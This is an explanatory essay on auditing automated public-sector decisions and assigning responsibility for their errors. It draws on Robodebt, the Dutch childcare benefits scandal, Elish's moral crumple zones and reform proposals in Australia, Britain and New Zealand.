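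The quality figures were in dispute. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that 54% of audited decisions were satisfactory, 40% were unsatisfactory but had the correct outcome, and 6% were wrong. The Home Office's figure for satisfactory decisions was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. When senior caseworkers checked the quality assessors' work on decisions, they rated only 38% of it satisfactory.

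The Home Office also planned to describe the middle group as "correct decisions with errors", which would let it report 94% of decisions as correct without changing any of them. The commentary *A quick one from me on the stats* argues that an error rate of 6% is implausibly low, because tribunals allowed 39% of the asylum appeals they decided between July and September 2025. Appealed refusals are not a random sample, so it is more telling that 74% of the refusals officials withdrew before the hearing in 2024 were withdrawn because the decision was wrong or partly flawed.

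For several years the Home Office could not send appeal results back to the units that had made the decisions, because its new case system did not support this. Caseworkers could see how many decisions they had finished but not how many had been upheld on appeal.

The United States may have a similar problem with veterans' benefits. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that the number of pending requests for a second review has doubled since President Trump returned to office, while the VA has been cutting its backlog of first decisions. The increase doesn't prove that decisions got worse, but an agency that reports a smaller backlog of first decisions should also report how many requests for review are pending.

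### Splitting the results

An average can hide poor results for one group. Suppose 6,000 of the invented agency's refusals went to people with irregular earnings. The audit covered 400 refusals, including 80 from this group, and 24 of those 80 were wrong. Another 24 were wrong among the other 320. The overall error rate was therefore 12%, but it was 30% for people with irregular earnings and 7.5% for everyone else.

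| Invented agency | Irregular earnings | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,800 (30%) | 1,800 (7.5%) | 3,600 (12%) |
| Appeals | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Overturned | 210 | 1,290 | 1,500 |
| Never corrected | 1,590 | 510 | 2,100 |

People with irregular earnings received a fifth of the refusals but accounted for three-quarters of the uncorrected errors. They were wrongly refused more often and appealed less. An agency that looked only at the number of overturned refusals would have concluded that wrongful refusals mostly affected other applicants.

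The difference in failure rates is too large to be chance, even with only 80 cases in the smaller group. Detecting smaller differences would take larger samples. A US state that audits 150 refusals of one type might have only 30 involving people from a particular ethnic group, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. NELP notes that measuring wrongful denials by race, gender or language would require more data.

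Splitting results by office can reveal inconsistent decisions, though the agency should first check whether the offices handle similar cases. According to Curda, the Board of Veterans' Appeals did not assess its judges' decisions for consistency, and it disagreed when federal auditors recommended that it study the subject. The agency should also split results by type of decision. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* found that insurers' denial rate for care after a hospital stay is much higher than their overall average.

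The agency should also split results by system version. If the failure rate was 8% before a July update and 16% afterwards, the annual figure would be about 12%, and the agency might not realise that the update had caused a problem.

### Comparing with the period before automation

To judge whether the software made decisions better or worse, the agency needs to compare a failure rate of 12% with officials' failure rate without the software. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, for example, reports that some Medicare Advantage insurers' algorithms substantially increased refusals of care after a hospital stay. Someone who saw only the later figures might have assumed that insurers had always refused that often.

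Suppose that before it introduced the software, the invented agency also received 100,000 claims a year but refused 24,000, and 10% of those refusals were wrong. The failure rate has risen by only two percentage points, but the number of wrong refusals has risen by half, from 2,400 to 3,600. If the agency audited 400 files from each period, it could easily mistake the change in the rate for chance. It would need nearly 4,000 files from each to be likely to detect the change. The agency should therefore compare the number of wrong refusals as well as the rate, and give the margin of error for both.

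The same auditors should review old and new files in mixed order, without knowing which period each file came from, because standards can change over time. They also need to allow for changes in the law, the claimants and the staff. British asylum decisions were notably better in 2019 and 2020 than in 2025, but the Home Office changed its recruitment, training and interviews between those years, so a simple comparison could not isolate the effect of any one change.

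The most reliable method is to introduce the software first in some offices, preferably chosen at random, and compare them with the remaining offices over the same months. An agency that already uses the software in every office can still give a random sample of new claims to officials who don't see its recommendation. That would take some staff time, but it would show whether officials make different mistakes when they have to reach their own conclusions.

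## Who answers when the decision is wrong

The invented agency's audit implies that 2,100 people were wrongly refused and never paid, but it doesn't settle who has to put that right. Separate tests determine whether the agency has to undo the decisions, whether the state has to pay compensation, whether officials face discipline or personal liability, and whether a minister has to answer to Parliament.

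### Who has to prove what

Undoing a decision usually requires the least proof. A claimant before a benefits tribunal doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault, only that the tribunal should reach a different conclusion. If the agency says she owes it money, the agency normally has to prove the debt. Automation makes errors harder to undo because the claimant sees only her own letter, while the fault may lie in a formula applied to thousands of people. The agency can see the pattern much more easily, but it might reopen only the cases that people bring to it.

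Compensation is harder to get. In Australia and England, an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, so the claimant needs another ground. For unjust enrichment, she must show that the state took her money without a legal basis. For negligence, she must show that the state owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her loss. Misfeasance in public office is harder still, because she must prove that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to harm her, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Where software is involved, one official may have approved the formula, another may know the law and a third may read the complaints, so perhaps none of them has the state of mind that misfeasance requires. People wrongly accused by Michigan's MiDAS program relied on the state constitution instead.

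An employer or integrity body can discipline an official only after proving, usually on the balance of probabilities, that the official personally broke a rule. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Large software projects take years, and by the time someone finds a fault, many of the people who built the system have changed jobs or retired.

By convention, ministers answer to Parliament for what their departments do, including things they were not told about. Political responsibility has no standard of proof, and whether a minister loses office depends on colleagues and voters. In an automated scheme, the most important choice may be a technical detail that the minister never hears about.

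### Robodebt

#### A year's pay divided by 26

Robodebt began as a proposal by Australia's Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink, to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The program took a person's annual pay from tax records and divided it equally among the 26 fortnights of the year. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly, and demanded repayment if they could not.

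Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread his annual pay of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. It would then wrongly count $1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits.

The law based entitlement on what people earned in each fortnight, which could not be worked out from annual tax records. The department dealt with this by making recipients disprove the debt. Some debts went back to the 2010-11 tax year, so people needed old payslips, perhaps from employers that had since closed. The department treated people who never saw its letter the same way as people who had cheated.

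#### Warnings and tribunal rulings

In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The paper it considered mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. Officials expected about 867,000 checks on recipients and savings of roughly $1 billion.

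From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but decisions at that level of the tribunal were not published and did not bind the department in other cases. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where a loss would have been public. Instead, it accepted the individual results and kept using averaging.

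Outside scrutiny did not stop the scheme either. Officials gave misleading information to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose 2017 investigation concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero before a judge could rule. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, did not advise that aspects of averaging were unlawful until September that year. In November the government conceded Deanna Amato's case and stopped raising debts on averages alone.

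The ordinary rules of litigation allowed the department to take each of these steps. Together, the steps meant that it could lose or settle each case and still keep the scheme, because nobody had a duty to apply the rulings to people who had not appealed.

#### Findings on named officials

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into Robodebt named six people in a sealed chapter of its report and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first took no action. An inspector criticised how the anti-corruption commission's head had handled a conflict of interest, and a retired High Court judge then recommended an investigation. Canberra Daily reported that the results were released in March 2026, followed by the sealed chapter.

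| Person | Position at the time | Royal Commission's finding | Anti-corruption finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Did nothing to ensure that Cabinet learned about averaging | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading officials at Social Services |
| Serena Wilson | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for the same reason |
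| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal basis in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services | Was knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Took no step to ensure that officials prepared the legal changes he had agreed to | No corrupt conduct |

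The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Their power to compel witnesses to answer questions made it easier to find out what happened, but key admissions obtained this way are not admissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was not strong enough.

A separate inquiry applied the public service's code of conduct, which covers carelessness as well as dishonesty. The New Daily's *Department bosses named in scathing robodebt report* (2024) reports that the inquiry found 12 current and former officials had breached the code a total of 97 times. Campbell accounted for 12 of the breaches, and the inquiry also found against her successor, Renée Leon. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the Australian Public Service Commission could investigate former agency heads. The Commission could still do little to people who had left beyond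 publishing the findings.

The different results for Campbell may be consistent. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how officials ran the scheme, but held that serious maladministration is often not corruption. A test that depends on dishonesty can miss people who failed to ask questions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributed Withnell's conduct partly to pressure, a rushed timetable and his colleagues' "profound ignorance" of social security law.

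The proposal was one of 51 in the budget submission for Morrison's portfolio, and the investigators accepted that he had relied on his officials, as ministers are expected to do. They blamed the two departments for failing to tell him that the law had to change. Morrison welcomed the findings in a statement in March 2026. The Greens complained that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free", as The Point (2026) reported. Both reactions are understandable, since a minister can be formally and politically responsible for a scheme without having personally done anything that an integrity body can punish.

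#### The settlements

The first class action, *Prygodicz*, began in November 2019 and relied on unjust enrichment and negligence. The government settled a year later. The Conversation gives the terms as $751 million in repaid debts and $112 million in interest. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that it was "quite another thing" to prove that they knew it was unlawful.

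The Royal Commission then uncovered much more evidence about what officials had known. In September 2024 the claimants appealed against the earlier settlement, in a case called *Knox*, and this time alleged misfeasance in public office. The government settled again in September 2025. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives the total as $548.5 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* breaks this down into $475 million for compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for running the payment scheme.

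The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Fixed payments were due to start in October 2026, but people who chose an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028. The average payment would be $3,800 if all of the roughly 125,000 people mentioned in AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* received a share.

Under the ordinary rules, some of that money could have gone back to the government, because compensation can count as income and reduce a person's benefit. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 17 September 2026 to prevent this, and it received royal assent the next day. The law exempts the payments from social security and veterans' income tests and from certain recovery rules, according to OPAX's parliamentary tracking page, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). An income tax exemption needs separate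 legislation, which the government has promised to propose by mid-2027, according to the Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well over twice the savings officials had expected. Taxpayers bear that cost. Because both cases settled, no court decided whether any official was personally liable.

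Parliament can also remove the duty to undo a decision. For more than 30 years, Australian officials calculated some people's earnings using another unlawful method, income apportionment. It could affect $4.4 billion in debts owed by more than three million people, according to the Parliament of Australia's research service. *Bills Digest No. 16, 2025-26* explains that the government asked Parliament to validate the method retrospectively, alongside debt waivers and a payment scheme. Parliament agreed. Recalculating decades of debts without the missing payslips might well have been impossible, but a claimant can now lose an argument about legality because Parliament changed the law afterwards.

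### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government accepted political responsibility more visibly. For years, the tax authority had made parents it accused of fraud repay a whole year's childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice", and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the following month.

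The resignation had limited effect, since an election was due two months later and Rutte remained prime minister after it. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The country's highest administrative court shared responsibility with the officials who used the risk model, because it had for years accepted the harsh reading of the law that required full repayment.

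The Dutch government chose speed over precision in compensating parents. It offered each parent it recognised as a victim a flat €30,000, and those with larger losses could claim more. Parents did not have to prove negligence or what any official had known. Officials still had to decide who qualified, however, and many parents waited years for an assessment of their full losses. The *Knox* settlement offers a similar choice between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, but it was reached only after a second court case.

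### Elish and the moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

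One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the state of the reactor, and early accounts emphasised human error. But a light on their control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, when it had stuck open. Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where automation had left them with little practice.

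An official who signs a recommended refusal is in a similar position. If the invented agency's 3,600 wrong refusals were spread evenly among its 50 officials, each would have signed 72 a year, 36 of them for people with irregular earnings. A manager who looked at all 1,800 mistakes of that kind would suspect the software, but one who looked only at a single official's 36 might conclude that she was careless. The organisation can therefore create a crumple zone unintentionally by investigating errors one person at a time.

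Robodebt fits Elish's argument less well. The investigations concentrated on senior people, not call-centre staff, partly because no official had considered the individual debts. The people closest to each decision were the recipients, who had to explain a discrepancy that the program had created. Dutch parents were similarly treated as fraudsters. When a decision is fully automated, the blame may fall on the person it is about.

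Elish describes a pattern in a few well-known cases but doesn't establish how often it occurs. An operator who is close to the system can also be at fault. For example, an official who fails to read a payslip that plainly contradicts the recommendation can't blame the designers for that.

### The case for a named official

Some public lawyers would answer that accountability is only workable if a named official is responsible for the decision, even though this may sometimes be unfair. A claimant needs somebody who can change the decision, and a court needs somebody to order. An official, unlike a program, can also be called to explain the decision to a tribunal or be dismissed. Without a named official, there is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome and each can truthfully say that somebody else could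 have prevented it.

Robodebt gives this view some support. If officials had been required to sign each debt and state the evidence for it, they would have had to write that the only evidence was an average. Many would have signed anyway, but some would probably have objected, and the written reasons would have given claimants something specific to challenge.

Making a person responsible for a decision achieves little if that person can't explain or fix what went wrong. Australian law already treated many computer decisions as the department head's own, but this did not lead anyone to check whether it was lawful to calculate welfare debts by averaging income. A case officer who accepts a wrong score can explain how she read the file, but not why the score was wrong.

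The two positions are easier to reconcile if the law separates responsibility for the individual decision from responsibility for the system. The claimant should have one named official, or at least one office, with the power to correct the result. A different named person should be responsible for the rules the software applies, as Finland already requires. Neither should be able to answer a complaint by saying that the other is responsible.

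### Dividing responsibility by knowledge and control

A fair division of responsibility depends on what each person could have known and what they could have changed. In this table, the system owner is the official in charge of the software's rules, testing and operation.

| Role | Could know | Could change | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case officer | The facts in the file and any warnings about the software | The outcome of the case | Considering the evidence and giving honest reasons |
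| Supervisor | Time per case, overrides and repeated errors in the team | Workloads, training and local targets | Giving officers a real chance to disagree |
| System owner | Test results, error rates and changes in the law | Rules, thresholds and whether a faulty step stays on | Keeping the software lawful and warning staff of its faults |
| Agency head | Legal advice, audits and tribunal rulings | Budgets and the future of the whole scheme | Legal authority, stopping the scheme and reopening cases |
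| Supplier | The design, its limits and faults found by other customers | The product and its documentation | Disclosing faults and helping to reconstruct decisions |

Suppose one software fault causes all 1,800 of the invented agency's wrong refusals to people with irregular earnings, or 150 a month. The supplier discovers the fault on 1 March but doesn't tell the agency until 1 April. The system owner then waits until 1 July to warn officials. If a prompt warning would have prevented the errors, the supplier should answer for the 150 wrong refusals in March and the system owner for the 450 from April to June.

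From July, an official who has the warning and enough time to check, but still accepts a double-counted wage record, is responsible for the resulting refusal. If her supervisor allows only three minutes a file, much of the responsibility passes to the supervisor, and if the agency head has refused to pay for a repair, it passes to the agency head. The agency must correct all the refusals, including those from before March, when nobody had reason to know about the fault, and it should not make claimants wait while it works out who is to blame.

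Dividing responsibility by what people knew can reward them for not finding out. The test should therefore be what a competent person in the role would have discovered. Under that test, the Robodebt team's ignorance of social security law would count against those who ran it, because they could have asked the department's lawyers. An agency head who had received several tribunal rulings against the same formula would have to explain why the agency was still using it.

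Suppliers need separate treatment because they usually hold no statutory power and have no contract with the claimant. The agency remains responsible to the claimant and has to recover its losses from the supplier. The agency's contract with the supplier should require notice of known faults, access to test results and help with old decisions. Without those terms, the system owner can't know much of what the role, as set out in the table, requires.

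Written records matter just as much when an agency uses consultants. The Royal Commission found that the consultancy PwC had substantially completed a report on Robodebt in 2017, and that the department paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report. Anti-corruption investigators later asked PwC for any record of an instruction not to finish the report. PwC produced eight documents, and none contained such an instruction. An agency could prevent this by requiring consultants to deliver every draft and having a named official record what the agency did in response.

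### Reform in Australia

On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill as one standard for the whole federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and offer a fast review. According to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), people would also learn when automation had determined an outcome.

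The bill would put the main duties on agencies and give an official the power to correct high-risk results. That would help older people whose aged-care funding officials currently can't change. The power could also create new crumple zones if agencies gave it to officials without the time or information to use it. The provisions on overseeing the systems may therefore matter more than the override. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement two Royal Commission recommendations, for a legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support, and this one does not appear to have become law.

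The government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a general framework for automated decisions from late 2024, but the government does not appear to have introduced a bill. Its policy on AI has required agencies to name accountable officials since September 2024. This requirement comes closest to making a system owner answerable, but it is part of an internal policy that a claimant would struggle to enforce. Like the EU's AI Act, the policy would probably not have covered Robodebt.

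Another independent MP, Andrew Wilkie, introduced a bill in August 2025 that would amend social security law to carry out other Robodebt recommendations. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Responding to Robodebt) Bill 2025* (2025) lists it as still before the House of Representatives.

### Reviews in Britain and New Zealand

The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, plans a project on automated decisions in the public sector. Its *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) notes that public law developed to hold human officials accountable, and that judicial review is not well suited to examining automated decisions. The Commission will start by identifying important government systems and the legal barriers they face. It may then recommend a general framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or only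 a guide to good practice.

The Law Commission's project has not yet proposed who should be responsible, and its three possible outcomes would allocate responsibility very differently. A general statute could create duties for system owners that claimants could enforce, while a guide would leave the responsibilities of the named official and the department largely unchanged. The Commission also has a project on internal reviews, which aims to make agencies learn from successful appeals. That project could address the failure in Robodebt more directly if it led to a duty to apply a tribunal's reasoning to similar cases.

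The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a private member's bill from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones in the 2024-26 session, would act sooner by making public authorities assess the impact of their systems and meet transparency standards. Its duties would fall on the authority as a whole, so each authority would still decide which official had to carry them out.

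New Zealand has no overarching law on automated decisions by government. In April 2026 its justice minister asked the Law Commission to review the subject, and work was due to begin around the middle of the year. The Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) defines automated decision-making to include technology that only assists a decision, so the review can consider officials who follow a system's recommendations as well as programs that act alone.

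Mark Hickford, the commission's president, said agencies now deal with legal risks separately, which leads to inconsistent practice, possible liability for the Crown and too much caution about useful technology. His comments suggest a framework in which each agency must identify and control the risks before using a system. The commission has not yet recommended how to divide responsibility within an agency. If the commission concentrates on protecting the Crown from liability, the result could be careful paperwork that gives claimants no one new to hold to account.
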